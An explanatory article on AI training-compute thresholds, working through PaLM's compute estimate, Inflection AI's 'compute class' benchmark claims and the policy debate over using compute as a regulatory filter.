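# Training-compute thresholds in AI disclosures: the PaLM-scale line, what it divides and how policy uses such lines

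## What is training compute, and how much did PaLM use?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it as a rough measure of a model's scale. More recently, legislators have begun to use it to decide which models and companies must follow special rules, most of which start at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The start-up Inflection AI drew an earlier, lower line in its technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023), which sorted language models by whether their training had used more compute than that of PaLM-540B, which Google announced in April 2022.

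Training-compute thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how the figure is calculated. PaLM is a convenient example because Google published nearly everything needed to calculate its training compute.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data equates one FLOP with a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. "Floating-point" is the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Large models need so many FLOPs that people write the totals as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten.

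FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. A chip that runs at 100 FLOP/s for one minute performs 6,000 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

Readers have to work out from context whether a figure is a total number of operations or a speed, because the spelling is inconsistent. Inflection's memo uses "FLOPs" for a total, Google's engineers write "peak FLOPs" for a speed, and chip specifications list speeds in "TFLOPS", trillions of operations per second.

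### What happens in training

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the developer scores the results and adjusts the parameters to make good results more likely.

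According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates count only the final pretraining run. They leave out the test runs before it and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, omitted fine-tuning because it was hard to estimate and used only a small fraction as much compute as pretraining. That was reasonable for the models in the study, but it becomes less reasonable as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act counts the later stages too. The usual figure for PaLM covers only pretraining.

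### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to calculate training compute. The European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines for companies that need to know whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. One of them works from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Inverse Scaling* credits this rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, counting both the forward and backward passes.

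In the forward pass, the model uses each token to make a prediction. Each parameter acts as the strength of one connection. The computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter takes two operations. For example, a layer that connects 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters and uses about 8.4 million FLOP per token.

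The computer then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains why this takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each layer, the computer must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters. It must also calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token. Updating the parameters adds little, since developers usually process a large batch of text before each update.

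Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would turn the 6 into a 3. Epoch AI counts them as two because chip makers generally do so when stating hardware speeds.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, because that computation grows with the length of the text and not with the number of parameters. It also counts the table that converts tokens into numbers, which has many parameters but needs almost no arithmetic. The error can be larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, counts only the parameters that each token uses. It also multiplies by the number of times the model goes through the data, so a text that the model reads twice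 counts twice.

PaLM avoids the mixture-of-experts problem. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model, describe it as dense, meaning that every token passes through all 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, and so:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same total, 2.53 × 10^24, in a table of well-known models. The table's entry for the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM is also exactly 6 × parameters × tokens, so both figures probably come from the same rule, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. An independent check has to use information about the hardware.

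### Counting the chip time

The other standard calculation ignores the design of the model and starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips across the network. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%.

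Peak speeds can be badly misleading unless they are corrected for utilisation. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) compare the A100 with the chip Google used to train PaLM. They report that the A100's peak speed is 1.13 times that of Google's chip, yet Google's chip was 1.15 to 1.67 times faster in benchmark tests with equal numbers of chips. Most of them worked at Google and they chose the comparison, but the general point does not depend on which chip was faster.

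Most of the figures needed to calculate PaLM's training compute are public. Jouppi and colleagues give the peak speed of a TPU v4 chip as 275 trillion FLOP/s, and Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM was trained on 6,144 of these chips.

Google has published two utilisation figures for PaLM, and both are correct. Narang and Chowdhery report 57.8%, while Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports 46%. The figures differ in what they count as useful work. Chips have limited memory, so in a large run they discard many intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. The higher figure includes this repeated work and the lower one, which Google calls model FLOPs utilisation, excludes it. When Google converts other companies' figures from one measure to the other, it multiplies by 0.75. This factor is consistent with the rule of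 6 × parameters × tokens, because a complete second forward pass adds 2 operations to the 6, and 6 is 75% of 8. The rule also leaves out repeated work, so 46% is the right figure for comparing the methods.

Utilisation varies enough between runs to distort estimates of training compute. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, reached only 21%, according to Google's document. An outsider who knew GPT-3's chips and hours but assumed PaLM's 46% would have estimated more than twice the compute actually used.

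The remaining term is time. Lennart Heim, who writes on compute and AI governance, quotes the PaLM paper: Google used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for a further 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That comes to about 8.4 million chip-hours, and the calculation is then:

8.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 275 trillion FLOP/s × 0.46 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 50% more than 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, probably because of downtime. The 46% utilisation measures the run's speed while training was progressing, but the reported hours also include time when chips stood idle or repeated lost steps. At a steady 46%, the 6,144 chips would have needed about 38 days to perform 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chip-hours Google reported equal 57 days on all of them. Some of the difference may also come from periods when the run was slower, and the totals are not detailed enough to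 separate these causes.

Averaged over all the reported hours, then, PaLM's chips performed useful operations at about 30% of their peak speed. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models when the true utilisation is unknown. That assumption would have given 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which is, partly by luck, much closer to the other method's result than the estimate based on the measured 46%.

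When Epoch AI has enough information for both methods, it prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, because hardware estimates typically require an assumption about utilisation. Chip-hours can also include time in which no useful training took place, as in PaLM's case. The better figure for PaLM is therefore about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the higher hardware estimate is well below 10^25 FLOP.

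### PaLM on a wider scale

The table compares PaLM's training compute with GPT-3's and with the two thresholds most common in current laws. The model figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | about 1/8 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1 |
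| 10^25 threshold | – | – | 1 × 10^25 | about 4 |
| 10^26 threshold | – | – | 1 × 10^26 | about 40 |

PaLM used about 8 times the training compute of GPT-3, a ratio that Inflection rounded up to "approximately 10x" in its memo. PaLM's total was about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP and a fortieth of 10^26. Running continuously at 46% utilisation, the 6,144 chips that trained PaLM would need about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^26.

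PaLM was very large for 2022. Narang and Chowdhery call its 6,144 chips the largest set-up of Google's TPU chips used to train a model up to then. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had used at most 4,096 chips of the previous generation. The gap in total compute was wider, as Gopher and Google's LaMDA each used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of PaLM's total. PaLM was also strong for its time, beating earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks in Google's own tests. In 2022, almost every known language model would have fallen below a line drawn at PaLM's training compute.

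Such a lead does not last long. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that pace, a series of models starting with PaLM in April 2022 would reach 10^25 FLOP within a year and 10^26 by late 2024.

Google published PaLM's parameters, tokens, chips, hours and utilisation, so anyone can still repeat the compute calculation and see where the two methods differ and by how much. Even a company that prefers not to publish such details can use PaLM as a reference point. Inflection, for example, kept its own model's architecture, dataset and training procedure secret, and said only that the model had used no more pretraining compute than PaLM and had trained on "thousands" of Nvidia's H100 chips.

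## Why did Inflection draw a line at PaLM, and what did it divide?

Inflection AI released the chatbot Pi in May 2023 and published the memo on Inflection-1, the language model behind it, on 22 June. Most of the memo consists of test scores for Inflection-1 and rival models, which varied widely in size. Inflection AI sorted the models into two "compute classes" in order "to offer a fair comparison", and divided the classes at PaLM's pretraining compute. PaLM is in the lower class.

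More compute usually brings higher scores, so comparing models trained with similar compute better shows how well each developer used it. Inflection also gave a practical reason for the split, writing that models below the line are usually faster to run for users and that companies can deploy them more widely, while models above it tend to perform best. The distinction suited Inflection's business. In its announcement the same day, the company said it had needed a model that it could run at scale for Pi's users but that was more capable than widely deployed models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA.

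The link between training compute and serving speed is loose, and Inflection qualified it with "usually". The arithmetic needed to process a token depends mainly on the number of parameters, while training compute also depends on the amount of training text. Google's PaLM 2-L, the largest version of PaLM's successor, is an example. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* uses leaked figures for PaLM 2 of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the leak is accurate, PaLM 2-L is above the line, with nearly three times PaLM's training compute, but needs about a third less arithmetic per token than PaLM, which is below the line.

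Several developers had not published their training compute. For these, Inflection wrote, "we make a reasonable guess", and gave as examples GPT-3.5, which it placed below the line, and GPT-4, which it placed above. It did not explain how it guessed.

The guess about GPT-4 seems right. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and even the bottom of that range is more than three times PaLM's total. GPT-3.5 is much harder to place. Epoch AI's table lists it at 2.58 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2% above PaLM, which taken literally would move it above the line. But the table marks the figure "speculative", a label Epoch AI uses for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the figure cannot show which side GPT-3.5 belongs on.

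### "Best in its compute class"

Inflection's main result came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and each prompt included five worked examples. Compute for LLaMA and DeepMind's Chinchilla is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, using the sizes listed in The Next Platform's *The Balancing Act Of Training Generative AI*. The compute figures for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

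| Model | MMLU score | Inflection's class | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.4 | PaLM or below | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 67.5 | PaLM or below | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM-540B | 69.3 | PaLM or below | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | PaLM or below (a guess) | 2.6 × 10^24, speculative |
| Inflection-1 | 72.7 | PaLM or below | not in the memo |
| PaLM 2-L | 78.3 | above PaLM | 7.3 × 10^24, from a leak |
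| GPT-4 | 86.4 | above PaLM | 2.1 × 10^25, rough |

Inflection-1 scored 2.7 points higher than the next-best model in its compute class, 5.6 points lower than PaLM 2-L and 13.7 points lower than GPT-4. Inflection called its model the best in that class and "behind only PaLM-2 (L) and GPT-4 overall".

Inflection-1's claim to be the best model in its compute class depends on where the line falls. Any line between PaLM and PaLM 2-L would have produced the same two groups. A line at 10^25 FLOP would have put PaLM 2-L in Inflection-1's class, and PaLM 2-L would have ranked first. A much lower line would have excluded PaLM, and beating PaLM was the most impressive part of the claim because PaLM had used the most compute of the models in the memo with published figures. Inflection never explained why it chose PaLM. One innocent explanation is that PaLM was well known and anyone could calculate its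 training compute.

The doubtful guess that GPT-3.5 belongs below the line matters less. If it belonged above, Inflection-1 would still have the highest MMLU score among the remaining models. The group would also no longer include the one model that outscored Inflection-1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 and Inflection-1 scored 35.4. Inflection acknowledged the lower score and said it had not worked specifically on coding.

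Inflection-1 was not the best on every test, either. On tests of common sense, it lost to PaLM on WinoGrande, 83.3 to 85.1, and led LLaMA by only a tenth of a point on HellaSwag. Its lead was clearer on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it scored 62.9 against 57.1 for GPT-3.5 and 56.6 for PaLM.

Inflection chose these tests mainly to assess knowledge and reasoning, and none of them measured safety. It ran them on Inflection-1 before the training that turned the model into Pi. It wrote that it added safety in that later stage and would describe the work in a separate memo. A model's compute class therefore gave no information about how safely the model behaved.

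Inflection, a private company, devised the classes for its own comparison, and they had no legal force. They grouped models rather than companies. Google had PaLM below the line and PaLM 2-L above it, and OpenAI also had a model on each side, if Inflection guessed correctly.

### Inflection-2 and a shifting class

Inflection crossed the PaLM-scale line within five months. Its 22 November announcement, *Inflection-2* (2023), reported that the company had trained its new model on 5,000 H100 chips for about 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times PaLM's total. The figure is plausible, since 5,000 chips would need about 78 days to reach it at 30% utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Inflection used 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic, which could have shortened the run.

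Inflection again claimed to have the best model "for its compute class", but this could not be the same class as in June. On the day of the original memo, the company had promised details of a model "in the same compute class as PaLM-2 and GPT-4". If Inflection-2 was in GPT-4's class, it was not the best model there, since it scored just under 80 on MMLU, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4*, against GPT-4's 86.4. Inflection itself ranked its model second in the world.

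Both claims can be true only if a new boundary separates Inflection-2 from GPT-4. Inflection did not state one. It placed PaLM 2-L in the class but did not say whether GPT-4 belonged there. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI debuts new flagship Inflection-2 LLM trained on 5,000 H100 chips* (2023) gave the likely reasoning, that people believed GPT-4 was larger and so had needed more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice as much compute as Inflection-2. In June, Inflection had grouped LLaMA with PaLM, even though PaLM used more than four times as much compute as LLaMA.

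Elon Musk's company xAI had borrowed the phrase by then. When it announced Grok-1 in early November 2023, it claimed that the model beat "all other models in its compute class", including GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-1 took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than PaLM. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but if it is roughly right, Grok-1 and Inflection-1 were on opposite sides of Inflection's original line. By the end of 2023, "compute class" could mean little more than a group of models that a company considered similar to its own.

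### Did Inflection-2.5 use 40% of GPT-4's compute?

Inflection stopped giving totals with its next model. Inflection AI's announcement *Inflection-2.5* (7 March 2024) reports that the new model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of GPT-4's training compute, and that Inflection-1 had reached about 72% with about 4%.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) remarked the next day that he had not known the figure was public. Inflection did not say what figure it had used for GPT-4 or where that figure came from, so converting Inflection's percentages into FLOP requires someone else's estimate.

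Epoch AI tried the conversion and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40 per cent of its central estimate for GPT-4 and less than the 10^25 FLOP that Inflection had reported for Inflection-2. Epoch AI thought the lower figure unlikely because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of tests, so it recorded the newer model at 10^25 FLOP instead.

That adjustment is reasonable but not certain. Inflection could have found a more efficient method and trained a better model with less compute. It could also have believed that GPT-4 used more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate. If Inflection-2.5 used 10^25 FLOP and the 40% figure is right, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

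Across that range, 40% of GPT-4's compute is between 3.3 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. All of these values are above the PaLM-scale line, so Inflection-2.5 is clearly above it too. But they fall on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which some legal duties now begin, so a percentage of GPT-4's unpublished total is not precise enough to show whether the model reaches that level.

The 4% figure is the best available evidence of how much compute Inflection-1 used. Combined with Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, it gives about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of PaLM's total, and the full range runs from 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^24. Inflection's two percentages also imply that Inflection-2.5 used ten times as much compute as Inflection-1, whatever GPT-4 used, so if Inflection-2.5 used 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-1 used about 10^24. Both estimates are below PaLM's total, so Inflection put its own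 model on the correct side of the line, assuming its 4% was accurate.

The June memo therefore also understated the model's efficiency. Inflection claimed only that Inflection-1 beat PaLM with no more compute, when it had apparently needed less than half as much. Some of that advantage came from better training methods, since Inflection-1 appeared more than a year after PaLM.

The performance percentages deserve more caution, because an average such as 72% depends heavily on the choice of tests. In the June memo, Inflection-1's score was 84% of GPT-4's on MMLU but only 53% of GPT-4's on HumanEval. The Decoder also pointed out that, in the new MMLU comparison, Inflection used a more elaborate prompting method for Inflection-2.5 than it had for Inflection-1's score of 72.7, which makes the improvement between the two models look larger than it was.

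### From models to companies

In mid-2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, posted *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The user argued that Inflection belonged in the same group as OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and that it seemed to put less effort into safety than they did.

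Part of the evidence for the argument was that Inflection had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, close to Anthropic's figures at the time. Inflection-1 also performed about as well as GPT-3.5, and the company seemed to be training a model to match GPT-4. It planned to expand its training cluster of linked chips to about 22,000 H100s. None of this evidence depended on whether Inflection-1 used more or less training compute than PaLM.

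The user made three estimates of the speed of Inflection's cluster to judge how much computing power the company already had. The estimates ranged from 6.7 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a factor of 54, which the user described as about two orders of magnitude. Readers found two mistakes, and correcting them brings the estimates much closer together.

| Basis of the estimate | Original figure (FLOP/s) | Corrected figure (FLOP/s) |
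|---|---|---|
| About 3,600 H100s at their data-sheet speed | 3.6 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Time Inflection would need to train GPT-4 | 6.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| An 11-minute benchmark run | 2.3 × 10^18 | no new figure |

The largest error was in the H100's speed. The user had assumed 10,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip, but a reader replied in the comments on *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* that the true figure was 1,000 trillion or less, at most a tenth of what the user had assumed.

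The second estimate started from Inflection's belief that it could train GPT-4 in four months on a cluster three times the size of its existing one. The existing cluster would therefore need a year, so the user divided Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's total training compute by the number of seconds in a year to get the cluster's compute per second. Another reader divided the result by an assumed utilisation of 40% to make it comparable with the data-sheet figure.

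The benchmark estimate is the weakest. The Next Platform reported that Inflection and its partners had completed a standard GPT-3 training test in 11 minutes on 3,500 H100s. The test stops when the model reaches a set log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. The user did not know how much compute that required and assumed it equalled the compute for the entire training of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A reader noted that the test uses only 0.4% of its dataset, but nobody worked out a better figure. The corrected estimates agree to within a factor of about two, but some of that agreement is luck because one of them depends on the shaky GPT-2 assumption.

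Even the cluster's exact speed would not have shown what Inflection had trained. One reader complained that comparing a cluster with the compute used for GPT-4 was like confusing watts with watt-hours. Inflection's existing chips could have matched PaLM's training compute in about six weeks on the user's lowest estimate, or about three weeks on the corrected H100 figure at 40% utilisation. Inflection therefore had the means to train a model above the line, although its only published model was below it.

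Another reader accepted that Inflection had the compute but doubted that the company would matter as much as OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta. The reader distrusted Inflection's publicity and thought the Inflection-1 memo offered benchmark results with little explanation. The reader had also noted that CoreWeave, a cloud provider, owned at least some of the chips.

In April 2024 the user withdrew the claim, writing that after "the recent breakup of Inflection" the company no longer seemed on track to become a major AGI lab. Mustafa Suleyman, its co-founder and chief executive, had moved to Microsoft. Inflection had announced Inflection-2.5 in March, and the breakup did not change the compute behind that model.

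## What is a compute threshold meant to track, and how well does it?

Inflection used its line to compare models trained with similar amounts of computation. Legislators use a compute threshold as a proxy for something else, and they do not always specify what. It could be a proxy for a model's general capability or for the harm the model might do. It could also be a proxy for the developer's resources, on the grounds that a company able to pay for so much computation can also pay for safety tests and paperwork. Or the threshold could only identify models that need a closer look, without assuming that they are dangerous.

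A harmless model above the line is a mistake if the line is meant to indicate risk, but an ordinary result if the line only selects models for testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, advises policymakers to choose a measure that fits the rule's purpose. It suggests head count or revenue for a rule meant to spare start-ups, tests of a dangerous skill for a rule against misuse of that skill, and the number of users for a rule about large-scale disruption. It classes training compute as a measure of what a model cost to make, and notes that policymakers have used it as a stand-in for capability, misuse and harm.

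### From compute to capability

The argument that compute indicates capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers found these regularities by training many models of different sizes and measuring each one's log-perplexity, also called its loss. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises. A common form of the law is:

loss ≈ E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss that more compute can reduce, and a sets how quickly it shrinks.

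As an illustration, E could be 1.7, a could be 0.15, and the reducible part could be 0.2 at PaLM's training compute. DeepMind's 2022 study of Chinchilla implies similar values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.86 |
| 10^26 | 0.12 | 1.82 |

Forty times as much compute lowers the loss by less than 5%, although each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The curve has no bend at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so the scaling law gives no reason to put a threshold at either point.

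The law also assumes that developers use similar methods and divide their compute sensibly between parameters and text. PaLM had far more parameters for its amount of text than DeepMind's study recommends. Chinchilla came within two points of PaLM on MMLU with less than a quarter of the compute.

Lower loss matters only if it brings useful or dangerous skills. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of such thresholds, accepts that skills do not improve evenly as loss falls. Larger models do worse on some tasks, although on several of these, still larger models improved again. Other skills seem to appear suddenly, but this can be an effect of the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for exactly correct answers hides gradual improvement.

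Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the gap between loss and skills is a much bigger problem. She argues that scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss, and not always even that. Each data point requires training a whole model, so many published laws rest on fewer than 100 points. Code generation has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have developed erratically. A regulator worried about a particular skill therefore cannot use a general scaling law to find the amount of compute at which it will appear.

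Hooker also points to small models that beat much larger ones. On a public leaderboard for language models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) beat Falcon (180 billion), and Aya 23 (8 billion) beat BLOOM (176 billion).

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute as a measure than they look, because a model with fewer parameters can still use more compute, as PaLM 2-L probably did. In both of Hooker's pairs, the smaller model was also newer. The examples show that methods improved, which is a problem for a threshold that stays fixed for years, but they don't show that extra compute fails to improve models built with the same methods.

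*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that although small models sometimes outperform larger ones, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A regulator looking for the leading models would therefore have found them above a high threshold, even if some models above it were mediocre. OpenAI's releases in 2025 tested that claim.

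### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The link between compute and risk can weaken quickly over a chain like this. Nobody has measured the three correlations, but suppose that each is 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, and that compute affects risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

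Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers from a company that develops language models, mainly challenges the link between capability and risk. A model trained on toxic or sensitive material can do harm at any size. A model that summarises hospital patients' notes can do more damage than a similar one that searches a historical archive. Cohere compares using a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Hooker adds that two models can use the same amount of compute even if only one has had safety training.

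Cohere's briefing is not independent support for Hooker's paper, because it summarises her arguments and she led the company's research lab at the time. Aya 23, one of her examples of a strong small model, came from that lab. Her arguments may still be right, and Heim and Koessler accept several of them.

They reply that other rules should deal with harms unrelated to compute. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so the rule should apply to that use. Copyright and privacy problems arise in models of every size, so those rules should apply to all models. In their view, most AI regulation should ignore training compute. Transformer's article would reserve thresholds for "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. If those abilities appear first in the most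 advanced models, regulators should test those models first.

This answers the comparison with wattage, provided that the other rules exist and work. It is less convincing against Cohere's complaint that safety teams have limited time, and that work on hypothetical dangers leaves less of it for bias and misinformation. How much time is diverted depends on how many models are above the line and what their developers have to do.

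Critics and defenders of compute thresholds come closest to agreement on specialised models. A 2023 US executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. She adds that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, are also unsure that they suit biology, where scaling laws are less well established and data quality matters more. Specialised tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many small research groups.

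Language coverage can also distort the measure. Hooker points out that a multilingual model needs extra compute for every language it handles. A model could therefore cross a fixed threshold because it serves speakers of more languages, even if it is no more capable in any one language than a model below the threshold.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main argument holds even if compute is only loosely linked to risk, as long as compute is a good enough way to choose which models deserve testing and is easier to use for that than the alternatives.

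A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the run begins, so regulators can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Developers can measure dangerous skills only once they have a model to test, and can count users only after release. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying skill, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model.

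Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. Their figures also imply that the chips run at about 72% of their 16-bit peak speed. At a more typical 40%, the runs would cost about $13 million and $130 million.

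On either estimate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exclude most academic groups but not a well-funded start-up such as Inflection, which had raised $1.5 billion when it trained a model with about that much compute. Training compute is still a better guide than head count to who can afford safety work. Bommasani and colleagues warn that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by head count, while a rule based on it could catch an enormous company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

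Under the proposal, regulators first use compute to select models. Developers then test those models for dangerous abilities, and the results determine which safety measures are necessary. Heim and Koessler recommend that rules based on a crude measure impose light duties, and that developers be allowed to drop precautions that tests show are unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency already assesses ecological risk in stages. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does.

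Without a filter, developers would have to test every new model. Transformer's article argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that only the largest companies could afford it. Hooker would also use a filter, selecting the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that includes more than compute, so her disagreement with Heim and Koessler is partly about which filter to use.

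Hooker also complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Heim and Koessler partly answer this by comparing thresholds with the largest models of the time. In mid-2024 they placed existing frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with the next generation above that range and older or smaller models below it. A regulator could choose a range based on how cautious it wanted to be. The PaLM-scale line would have fallen in the lowest range, between 10^24 and 10^25, which they considered very cautious. This comparison supports choosing a rough level, but it is not evidence that danger begins there.

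A filter makes two kinds of error, and the two-stage design corrects only one. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer pays for tests that find nothing, but if a dangerous model is below the line, the threshold does not trigger any tests. The argument for a filter therefore depends on keeping the line low enough to include dangerous models, which becomes harder as developers get more capability from less training compute.

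### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods allow developers to reach the same performance with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a developer could match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less compute. That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

Estimates for language models are higher and vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3 times a year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. In one direct check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because few models were suitable.

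The direct method can also produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless calculation could give a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold. This could happen if someone found a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart and assumed it would recur every month.

Any rate of efficiency improvement is also specific to a task and level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that estimates based on Hernandez and Brown's approach could differ by about a factor of ten depending on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods seem to have saved less.

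The table applies three rates to PaLM over the four and a half years from its announcement to October 2026. The rate of 6 times a year is included as a value between the other two. The last column shows how long the run would take on PaLM's original 6,144 chips at 46% utilisation. The table illustrates compound growth and does not measure what anyone has achieved.

| Assumed gain per year | Total reduction | Compute to match PaLM (FLOP) | Time on PaLM's chips |
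|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 140 times | 1.8 × 10^22 | 6.5 hours |
| 6 times | about 3,200 times | 8.0 × 10^20 | 17 minutes |
| 10 times | about 32,000 times | 8.0 × 10^19 | under 2 minutes |

The highest rate implies that a model could match PaLM with about one four-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens. That is hard to believe, and a median from a few scattered comparisons probably should not be extended over so many years. The lowest rate is easier to accept, but even that cuts the compute needed to match PaLM by a factor of more than 100.

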